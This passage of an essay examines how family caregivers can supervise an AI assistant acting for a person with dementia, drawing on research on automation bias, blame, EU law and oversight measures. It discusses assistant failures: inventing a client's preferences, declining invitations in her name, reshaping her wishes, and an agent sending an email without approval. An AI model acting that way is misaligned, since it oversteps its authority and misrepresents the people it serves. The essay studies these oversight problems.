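Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, analyse a similar problem for what they call twin agents. These are AI systems that represent a particular office worker to colleagues when the worker is away. If a colleague doubts what the agent writes, there are three possible causes, and they can look identical from outside. Applied to the lunch, they are:

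| Cause | What happened | What Daniel should do |
|---|---|---|
| He did not know Maria's view (an "epistemic gap") | She now finds her sister's house too noisy | Leave the message alone |
| The assistant's picture of Maria is incomplete (a "schema gap") | Its notes date from the winter, when she avoided going out | Correct the notes and accept the invitation |
| The model made an error (a "model artifact") | It invented the preference | Accept the invitation and check its other messages |

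A wrong diagnosis can do lasting damage. If Maria does find the house too noisy and Daniel tells the assistant that she loves going there, his mistake will replace a correct record of her wishes, and the assistant will accept later invitations. An accurate message might also lead him to trust the assistant less with refills.

Andersson and Elmqvist base their analysis on early design work for agents representing office workers, and have not yet tested it with users. They argue that colleagues cannot learn when such an agent is likely to be wrong, because they have no independent way to find out what the person it represents thinks. This seems too strong for an office, where a colleague can ask the person once they return. It is closer to the truth for Maria, because although Daniel can ask her about lunch, and often should, she may have forgotten the invitation or say yes to end the call.

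They also hold that a twin agent should never impersonate the person or commit to anything on their behalf. Maria's assistant does both when it turns down lunch in the first person. Maria's sister may not know that an agent wrote the message, as a colleague in an office would, so she may have no reason to ring and ask whether Maria meant it.

One of their proposals is to link each message to something the person wrote or said. If a message cited Maria telling the day centre on Tuesday that she was tired of noisy lunches, Daniel could ring the centre to check. But Maria leaves a much smaller record for an agent to cite than an office worker does, and some of it describes what she wanted before her dementia changed what she can enjoy. For many messages, the only source would be what Daniel told the assistant when he set it up, so he would be checking its account of Maria against his own.

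## Who gives the supervisor the task, and who answers for failure

So far Daniel has supervised Maria's assistant because he installed it. Suppose instead that a care agency introduced it for Maria and 39 other clients. Checking 100 actions per client each week, at a minute per action, would take about 67 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs. The agency doesn't hire anyone to do this, but names a relative in each care plan as the assistant's supervisor. Daniel learns from a letter that he has been named.

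This is abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and it tends to make the operator's role a by-product of the automation. The agency had Daniel check the assistant's work because the assistant couldn't check its own, and nobody there asked what he could do well.

Abuse then promotes misuse and disuse. Daniel has no spare time, so he approves refills without reading them. He also has only one switch, which turns the whole assistant off. In the earlier breakdown of Maria's week, the assistant got six of 15 taxi bookings wrong but 81 of the other 85 actions right. Daniel would like to stop only the taxi bookings, but he must either accept six wrong bookings a week or give up 81 useful actions. Keeping the assistant looks like misuse and switching it off looks like disuse, but the agency left him no better choice.

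Giving a person the work the assistant can't do isn't always abuse. Daniel could do that work properly if the agency paid him for half an hour a week, sent him the doctor's current prescriptions and gave him a separate switch for each job. A family can also make the agency's mistake on its own. When Daniel first handed the pharmacy calls to the assistant, he didn't consider what the pharmacist used to tell him.

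### Who takes the blame

If Maria takes the wrong tablets, people will ask who was supposed to be checking, and the care plan names Daniel. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people get blamed this way after accidents with automated systems. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

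One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, though the operators had acted on wrong information from the plant's displays.

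The rules for approving a system can also leave the operator as the only one to blame. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control of the plane. All 228 people on board died. By the certification standard, the autopilot hadn't malfunctioned, so only the pilots could be at fault. The terms of a care app could have the same effect if they require the user to review every action, because any harmful refill would then count as the user's failure to review it.

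A supervisor can deserve some of the blame for a failure and still receive too much of it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled. The safety driver was looking down, and police said she had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

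Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Technicians could learn of an overdose only from patients who felt pain. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault.

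Daniel is in much the same position as that technician, but it seems optimistic to expect people to excuse him too. The Therac patients could say that they were in pain, and a series of injuries in hospitals led to inquiries. One wrong refill in one flat probably wouldn't lead to an inquiry, and the app's record would show that Daniel pressed "approve".

Elish studied publicised accidents and public perceptions of blame, so the cases are weak evidence about families, where a sister may blame Daniel or he may blame himself. But Elish warns that people who think they are at fault may not use their legal rights. If Daniel blames himself for the wrong dose, he may never report it to the maker, whose assistant will go on copying old doses in other homes.

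### Is calibration the wrong target?

A critic could conclude that calibrating Daniel's trust is the wrong main goal. The argument goes like this:

1. Daniel lacks the evidence to judge the assistant, because he learns of only about four of its ten weekly errors.
2. He cannot change the assistant. Even if he knew its exact error rates, he could only check it more or use it less.
3. He may take the blame for its errors anyway.
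4. Effort spent on calibrating supervisors would therefore do more good if it went into changing what providers and agencies do.

The second premise is the strongest. Suppose the assistant makes two wrong refills a week in each of 10,000 homes because it copies the previous dose. If every supervisor learned to catch half of them, 10,000 wrong refills a week would still go uncaught, and every family would have spent time to achieve that improvement. The maker could prevent most of the errors in all those homes by having the assistant check the current prescription first.

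The other two premises support the conclusion less well. If Daniel lacks evidence, one answer is to give him some. Unfair blame is a reason to change who answers for errors, but Daniel could still protect Maria if his trust were well calibrated, even while people blamed him unfairly. However, a company that can blame the supervisor has less reason to fix the product.

John Lee, who co-wrote the 2004 model of trust, now questions calibration as a goal. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argue that the aim is to support a process of trusting in which the automation responds to people, rather than to maximise or even calibrate trust. They want researchers to consider how people can influence automation as well as how it influences them. They suggest that as automation becomes more capable, its ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than its reliability.

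A responsive assistant that couldn't open the clinic's letter would ask Daniel about it. If he corrected one clinic date, it would check later bookings for the same mistake. He could then improve the assistant, which calibration alone doesn't let him do.

No validated measure of this quality exists yet. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee (not John Lee) propose five working criteria, including whether the machine reports early enough that it lacks what it needs for a task. Another is that the machine should put shared goals, such as a commander's, ahead of the goals of the person working with it. It is clear who the commander is in an army, but in Maria's home the assistant might treat Maria, Daniel or the agency as the commander, and it would behave differently in each case.

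Responsiveness also depends on someone noticing a problem. If nobody knows a dose was wrong, the assistant will get no complaint to respond to.

Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a different objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, where "bidirectional" means that people and AI systems should adapt to each other. They argue that calibrating trust makes sense only when the correct answer is knowable, the standard for judging the AI stays the same, and everyone has already agreed on what the decision is about. In their example, a hiker asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust was justified, but path length was the wrong basis for the decision.

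A refill fits the conditions for calibration well because there is a current prescription to compare it with, but Maria's lunches with her sister don't fit them well. If the assistant declines the lunches for six months, Maria may get used to staying at home and start to prefer it. The assistant would then be right about what she wants partly because it had changed what she wants. Daniel's trust in its ability to predict her wishes could be perfectly calibrated, and he could still completely miss that it had changed them.

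The objection applies to only part of the assistant's work. In the invented breakdown, nine of the ten weekly errors were in refills, transport and bills, tasks that usually have right answers. The breakdown may understate errors in messages, which are harder to count. Benk and Sokol themselves say that trust still matters and that calibration is useful for well-defined problems.

There is also a good reply on Daniel's behalf. He knows things about Maria that no provider can. He knows, for example, that the friend she keeps asking to visit died in March. Relatives often misjudge what a person wants, but a company with no history with Maria has even less to go on. Daniel's knowledge is a reason to give him a part in supervision, though a narrower one than checking everything:

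| Error | Who could best detect it | Who could best prevent the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Refill at an old dose | The pharmacist or the doctor | The maker, by checking current prescriptions |
| Car on the wrong day | The clinic | The maker, by confirming dates with the clinic |
| Bill paid twice | The bank, or Daniel | The maker, by blocking duplicates |
| Message that invents a preference | Maria, or sometimes Daniel | The maker, with Daniel and Maria correcting its notes |

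The critics are therefore right to object to calibration as the main defence against hidden technical errors, and the maker or the agency should answer for those errors. But Daniel still needs reasonably calibrated trust to decide when his own judgement is better than the assistant's.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in requiring companies to prepare people for automation bias, though only for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

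Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias by name. They see two problems with it. The duty to enable awareness falls only on the provider, although the overseer's organisation and working conditions also cause automation bias. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that bias affected a decision often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Awareness may not help much either, since training and instructions did not prevent automation bias in the research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

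The Act calls organisations that use a high-risk system "deployers" and gives them their own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. An agency that only sent Daniel a letter would fall well short of these duties.

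However, these duties may never apply to Maria's assistant. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two kinds of high-risk AI. The first is AI in regulated products that need an outside assessment, such as some medical devices. The second is AI for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, these uses fall in areas including biometrics, employment, access to essential services and law enforcement. Ordering shopping, booking taxis and writing to relatives are not obviously Annex III uses.

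Some home monitoring could be classified as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that the draft puts systems that infer patients' health from signals such as their gait in this category. A sensor that monitors how Maria walks might therefore face stricter rules than an assistant that orders her tablets.

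As of December 2026, the high-risk rules, including Article 14, also don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment effective 27 July 2026 moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

Even when it does, it will give family caregivers no duty. The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity", and Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the current text, shows a matching exemption in Article 2. What other people owe Daniel depends on who introduced the assistant:

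| Who introduced it | Daniel's duty under the Act | What others owe him |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel, for the family | None | A system designed for effective oversight, but only if it is high-risk |
| An agency, and it is not high-risk | None | Support in learning about AI, if he operates it on the agency's behalf |
| An agency, and it is high-risk | None | Training, authority and support as well, once the rules apply |

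The last two rows assume that a court would treat an unpaid relative as someone working on the agency's behalf or as an overseer the agency has assigned. The wording seems to allow this, but nobody has tested it.

Exempting families is sensible, since few people would help a relative if doing so made them answerable to a regulator. But as a result, the Act does least for family caregivers, who have less support than other supervisors.

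If Daniel holds a power of attorney for Maria, many countries require him to act in her interests, whatever software he uses. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defect in the assistant injured Maria, the maker could owe her compensation even without negligence. Daniel's failure to catch the error would not reduce what the maker owed her, though national law might let the maker recover some of the money from him. This divides responsibility better than the crumple zone does, but someone still has to discover that the assistant caused the injury.

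### The dependent person's say

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities starts from Maria's own right to decide, while the rules above concern who watches the assistant on her behalf. Article 12 gives people with disabilities legal capacity on an equal basis with others, including the right to control their own money. Governments must provide the support people need to use that capacity.

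Suppose Maria's sister invites her to lunch. In supported decision-making, Daniel helps Maria decide. He could show her a photograph of the house, remind her who will be there, and ask again after breakfast, when she usually thinks most clearly. The assistant then sends her answer. In substitute decision-making, Daniel decides for her and tells the assistant to decline because lunches tire her.

Countries disagree about whether substitute decisions are ever acceptable. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention said that governments must replace them with support. It said that when nobody can find out what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than their own view of the person's best interests. Canada and Australia have declared that they read the convention as allowing substitute decisions in some circumstances,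 and English law still lets others decide in the best interests of someone who lacks capacity.

The committee's position is hard to apply in severe dementia, where the best interpretation may be little more than Daniel's guess. Even so, it leads him to ask what the person would want, and the research on quality of life found that caregivers give different answers when they try to answer as the person would. The requirement is weaker for a young child. Under the UN's separate convention on children's rights, adults must give the child's views weight according to age and maturity.

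An assistant could help Maria make more of her own decisions. She could ask for a taxi without waiting for Daniel to finish work. But the tools he uses to supervise the assistant also let him supervise her. To check its messages, bookings and payments, he has to read her correspondence and know where she goes and what she buys. More monitoring might help him find more of the assistant's errors, but it would also leave Maria with less privacy.

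ShieldCart's mock confirmation page could count as support if the person agreed to it while they still understood it. Otherwise, the caregiver is making the decision and hiding it from the person with the most reason to object.

A "cancel" button has a similar problem, because Daniel can use it to stop a car the assistant booked for the wrong day or to stop a visit that Maria asked for and he finds inconvenient. In the invented week of approvals, he blocked one correct action. If it was a taxi to the day centre to see her friend, Maria lost an afternoon she had chosen, and the app recorded the block as proper supervision.

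Article 12 calls for safeguards against this, including protection from conflicts of interest and regular review by an independent body. A family that installs an app at home has neither unless it arranges them. Someone other than Daniel, perhaps a worker at the day centre, could occasionally review the cancelled actions and ask Maria about them.

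## Which measures improve a supervisor's calibration

Daniel still has to decide each evening what to read and what to let through, no matter who is responsible for the assistant's errors. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 papers on using training, warnings, explanations or feedback to help people make such decisions. The results were mixed. All the studies took place in laboratories or online, and only two papers concerned medicine.

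Most of the papers measured calibration by comparing people's trust in a reliable system with their trust in a less reliable one, which is closer to a test of resolution. Someone who rates their trust at 95 out of 100 for a system that is right 80% of the time, and at 90 for one that is right 60% of the time, would pass this test while overtrusting both.

Wischnewski and colleagues also describe a study that gave people false figures for a system's reliability. Participants soon disregarded the figures and relied on the reliability they observed. Daniel observes too little to do the same, so it matters whether each measure requires feedback he doesn't get or expertise he doesn't have.

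### Practising on failures

People learn more from seeing automation fail than from being warned that it might. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 engineering students were trained to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also stayed silent during two of the ten practice faults.

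When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only received the warning overlooked it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. At the next miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned group seems to have learned nearly as much from one real failure as the others had from training.

The benefit was narrow, though. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. An earlier study that Bahner and colleagues describe found the reverse. Practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them look for missing alarms. If caregivers learn this way, practice with wrong taxi bookings may not help them catch problems with refills.

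Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey followed this up in *Misuse of automation* (2010) with 88 engineering students. Of those who saw one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, 4.5% followed another at the end, compared with 20.4% of those who had seen only correct ones until then. Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. An app's record that Daniel opened a refill is therefore weak evidence that he checked it.

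These students had hours of training, could diagnose the faults themselves, and received feedback. In the 2008 experiment, the experimenter told them after each practice unit how well they had detected faults, and in the 2010 simulator the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair.

An app could give Daniel similar feedback by planting practice errors. Airports do this with baggage screeners, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Once a week, the app might show Daniel a made-up refill with the wrong dose, next to a medication list. It would tell him at once whether he had caught the error, and would never send the refill to the pharmacy.

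This measure needs no report from Maria because the app already has the correct answer. It would show Daniel how well he checks, but not how often the assistant is wrong. It has not been tested with caregivers.

### A short return to doing the job by hand

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried a simpler remedy in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using three half-hour sessions of a flight simulation much like those in the monitoring experiments. People caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some of them then took over the automated task for ten minutes and caught significantly more failures after the automation resumed. The remedy worked whether everyone took a turn or only those who had been monitoring badly.

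The sessions left 40 minutes in which to observe the benefit, so the experiment cannot show whether it would last a week.

Daniel could still copy it by ringing the pharmacy himself once a month and going through Maria's tablets. The call would take ten minutes and require only what he knew before he had the assistant. It would renew his attention and give him new information, because he would hear the pharmacist's remarks again. For a tired caregiver, this is probably the training measure with the most benefit for the effort, even though the evidence comes from a simulator.

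### Deciding before seeing the answer

In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 199 people chose low-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in meals, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with designs that simply showed a suggestion and an explanation.

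People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so it may be smaller for caregivers who are tired late at night.

To decide before he sees the assistant's answer, Daniel also needs a separate source of information. If the clinic's letter is on his fridge, he can name the day of Maria's appointment before he looks at the booking. But if he tries to name the dose of a tablet, he will probably remember the last refill and make the same mistake as the assistant. Deciding first therefore suits taxis and invitations better than medicines. Even there it has a drawback, since the students in Dzindolet's experiments who decided first tended to underuse an aid that was better than they were.

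### Telling people what the system does badly

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether a warning about an AI's limits helps people with no expertise. They asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI's judgements of 15 skin lesions. Before starting, one group saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's answer.

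Compared with giving people minimal information, this measure had a small effect on how well their ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance, and only on some metrics. It had no effect on their overall trust once the researchers accounted for differences such as how trusting people were to begin with.

People's calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. This is unsurprising, because they never learned which of the AI's judgements were right. Daniel, similarly, seldom learns which refills were right.

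The particular cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their ratings were, while the instructions added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. Some of the effect of the cases may be arithmetic, because someone who always answers 70 looks well calibrated if the AI happens to get 70% of that person's cases right and badly calibrated if it gets 50%. The cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

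Still, a warning can help when people can act on it. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a driving study in which people who learned what an automated car could and could not do had fewer accidents in the less capable car. The skin-lesion warning gave people no way to tell which photographs had misled the AI.

The warning "may make mistakes with medicines" would be just as unhelpful to Daniel. He could act on "copies the last dose and does not see new prescriptions" without medical training, but the maker has to know about the limit and be willing to state it plainly.

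### Asking first when an action cannot be undone

An assistant could also work alone on most things and ask Daniel before it does anything costly or irreversible. People seem to want this. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer-science students delegate five tasks to OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

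| Task | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One admitted telling it to send the email but had still expected it to stop for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret" and suggest that it depends more on whether an action is irreversible and visible to others than on how much is at stake.

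The comparison is suggestive at best. The assignment check had the highest stakes, but the agent only picked out a file, and the student could look again before submitting it. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order. The study measured what students wanted, so it cannot show whether a confirmation step would have helped them catch a bad email.

The students were also protecting their own reputations. When the assistant declines lunch in Maria's name, Maria is the one who would regret it, and Daniel may not. So he needs a rule that doesn't depend on his feeling uneasy.

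Such a rule can start from the harm that nobody can reverse once an action has gone ahead. Call it *U*. If *p* is the chance that the action is wrong and *d* the chance that Daniel catches a mistake when he checks, asking him beforehand instead of letting him check later is worth *p* × *d* × *U* on average. Here are some invented values, with *d* at 50%:

| Action | Chance it is wrong | Harm nobody can undo | Value of asking first |
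|---|---|---|---|
| Car to the clinic | 40% | $50 | $10.00 |
| Message declining an invitation | 10% | $50 | $2.50 |
| Small bill | 10% | $4 | $0.20 |
| Routine message | 1% | $20 | $0.10 |

If Daniel values the minute at 50 cents, the assistant should ask about the cars and the refusals. That makes about 20 questions a week, 15 about cars and perhaps five about refusals. He can check bills later, because the electricity company will return a double payment. Refills need checking sooner than bills, because a wrong dose can do harm once Maria takes it. If delivery takes two days, Daniel can check the refill that evening without being interrupted at work.

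Applying the students' preference to every message would give Daniel 60 questions a week, nearly all about harmless messages, and he would soon approve them by habit. Even 20 questions will help only if he can see a mistake when he looks. The question about the car should show the date in the clinic's letter next to the date of the booking.

Ordinary software, rather than the assistant, should decide which kinds of action need approval. If the assistant decided, it could mistake a message of refusal for a routine courtesy and send it without asking.

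### What random checks can prove

Having Daniel confirm actions protects Maria from particular errors but gives him a distorted picture of the assistant, because he sees mostly its riskiest actions. For a fair estimate of its reliability, he needs a random sample. For example, the app could pick ten of the week's 100 actions at random for him to check carefully.

If the assistant's true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *e* gives the 95% upper limit, the highest error rate reasonably compatible with finding no errors. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small error rates the limit is about 3/*n*.

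| Checks with no errors | Weeks at ten a week | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 26% |
| 50 | 5 | 6% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% |
| 300 | 30 | 1% |

Daniel would need 300 checks without an error, about five hours of work over 30 weeks, to show that the assistant is wrong less than 1% of the time. One error would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

Random checks can stop a family from trusting a poor assistant much sooner than they can justify trust in an excellent one. If one action in ten is wrong, a caregiver making these checks has a 96% chance of finding at least one error in the first three weeks.

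The calculation assumes that a check reveals any error present. If checks reveal only a share *d* of errors, the limit becomes 3/(*nd*). Suppose Daniel checks refills on his phone, where he can recognise only one in 20 wrong doses. After 300 clean checks, the error rate could still be 20%. More checks of that kind would waste his time, and he would do better to get the doctor's medication list.

It also assumes that the assistant stays the same for 30 weeks. In the roughly 11 weeks between GPT-6 Astra and its successor, Daniel could make at most 110 checks, which would lower the limit to 2.7%, and he could not safely apply the result to the new model.

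An overall rate can also hide a task the assistant does badly. A random weekly sample of ten would include 1.5 refills on average, so checking 300 refills would take nearly four years. If he checked all 15 refills every week, it would take 20 weeks.

Random checks also prevent little harm by themselves. With ten of them, Daniel would find one of the week's ten errors on average, while with ten checks of refills and transport he would find between two and three. He needs some of each, but he should estimate the overall error rate only from the random ones.

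### Feedback that bypasses the assistant and Maria

To check anything properly, Daniel needs a source other than the assistant's list or Maria's memory. He can use a confirmation that the pharmacy sends straight to his phone, but not one that the assistant summarises for him.

In the earlier model of hidden errors, Daniel's trust settled at a level that depended on *q*, the share of errors he learns of. Better sources raise *q*. The improvements here are guesses:

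| Job | Share right | New source | *q* before and after | Trust before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refills | 87% | Doctor's medication list | 0.05 → 0.8 | 0.99 → 0.89 |
| Transport | 60% | Text from the clinic when Maria arrives | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Small bills | 90% | Bank statement, as before | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

Daniel would now trust the assistant slightly less with refills than with bills, which is the right order. He would only need to compare two numbers to see this, even if he didn't understand medicines.

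The doctor's own medication list is a better standard than pharmacy records, which can share the assistant's errors. If the doctor's new prescription never reached the pharmacy, the pharmacy's record will match the assistant's and both will be wrong. Daniel may need Maria's permission or legal authority to see the doctor's list and to receive alerts from her bank.

Records also show what happened more clearly than what didn't. A bank statement shows a bill that the assistant paid twice, but it has no line for one the assistant forgot. To find a forgotten bill, Daniel needs a list of the payments he expects each month.

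Sensors can fill some gaps. A door sensor can show that Maria went out at ten, though not that she reached the right clinic. Cameras show more, but they are more intrusive and still miss things. In a two-week experiment in *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia*, raters used tablet video to judge whether people with dementia had started a daily task alone or with help. Video was missing or unusable for 29 of 239 trials, even though the researchers had set up the recording for that purpose.

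A second person could be the best source for Maria's outings and wishes. If Daniel and a day-centre worker each catch half of the errors independently, together they catch 75%. If each assumes the other has checked, they may catch fewer than Daniel would alone. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, so having a second person check the same list doesn't guarantee that more errors are caught. Asking the worker a different question, such as whether the car came, before showing them what the app recorded would help more.

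Alarms need to send a regular signal that they still work. Maria's door sensor could send one every evening, and Daniel's phone could ring if it failed to arrive. Daniel would then learn of a broken connection within a day instead of weeks. The phone has to check for the signal itself, because a failed server can't send an alert. If parents' phones had done this during the Dexcom outage, the parents could have learned the same night that the alerts had stopped.

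The signal proves only that the connection works. Daniel can also test the sensor by opening the door when he visits and checking whether his phone rings.

### One AI checking another

Another AI system could do some of this checking. *Caregiver-in-the-Loop AI* (Lai, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, could help verify that people with dementia had done what they were reminded to do. GPT-4 turned each reminder into a follow-up question, then rated each answer as high, medium or low concern for the caregiver.

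Two caregivers who helped with the design recommended asking about things the person can see. "Is the stove knob in the off position?" relies less on memory than "Did you finish cooking?" Daniel could do the same without AI by asking Maria on the phone how many tablets are left in the box.

The researchers tested GPT-4 on 192 possible answers, three for each of 64 reminders from two families. It sorted 189 correctly when given some background about the families and 187 without that background. But GPT-4 had also written the answers, and neither caregivers nor people with dementia used the system. The researchers left out reminders about medication for safety reasons.

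The result shows that GPT-4 can sort plausible answers by urgency, which is useful, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 can tell whether somebody turned off the stove. If Maria says "yes, it's off" while the stove is on, GPT-4 will reach the wrong conclusion even if it reads her answer correctly. Lai and colleagues designed the system for people with early dementia, who can still respond to such questions. They also ask whether it would relieve caregivers or just give them another system to supervise.

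A checker that reads the assistant's records instead of questioning Maria has a different weakness, which is that it misses errors caused by information neither system has, such as the new prescription. Suppose the assistant gets 10% of its actions wrong and the checker misses one error in five at random. Then 2% of all actions are wrong and uncaught. If half of the errors come from missing information, the checker misses all of those and one in five of the rest, so the uncaught share rises to 6%.

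Agreement between two AI systems is weaker evidence than it seems, even if different companies made them. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one set of benchmark results, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Giving a checker its own source of information matters more than using a separate model. A checker that can read the doctor's list directly could catch an old dose that a much more capable model would miss if it saw only the assistant's notes. A few lines of ordinary code that compare the two doses might be enough for this.

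### What only the provider can measure

Some errors are too rare for any family to measure. Suppose the assistant sends Maria's medical details to a stranger once in 10,000 actions. At 100 actions a week, this would happen in her home about once every two years. Daniel would need 30,000 random checks without an error to show that the rate was below one in 10,000, which would take about 58 years at ten checks a week. A provider with 10,000 such homes would have about 100 cases every week.

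The provider can also test an update before families depend on it. It could give the old and new versions the same 3,000 simulated refills, including many where the doctor has just changed the dose. If the new version got all of them right, its error rate on refills like those would probably be below 0.1%. Daniel can't see how the new version handles a dose change until the doctor changes one of Maria's doses, when a mistake could affect the medicine she takes.

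Only the provider can compare methods of supervision across many homes. If the families agreed to take part, the provider could have half the supervisors confirm every refill and the other half confirm only changed doses, plant the same practice errors in both groups, and see which group caught more. This would test what are now guesses about caregivers.

But the provider's logs miss the same errors that Daniel's phone does. To learn the true error rate for refills, the provider would have to pay pharmacists to compare a random sample of refills with current prescriptions, with the families' permission. A sample of 3,000 would take one provider a few weeks, and the provider could then tell caregivers like Daniel which job to watch.
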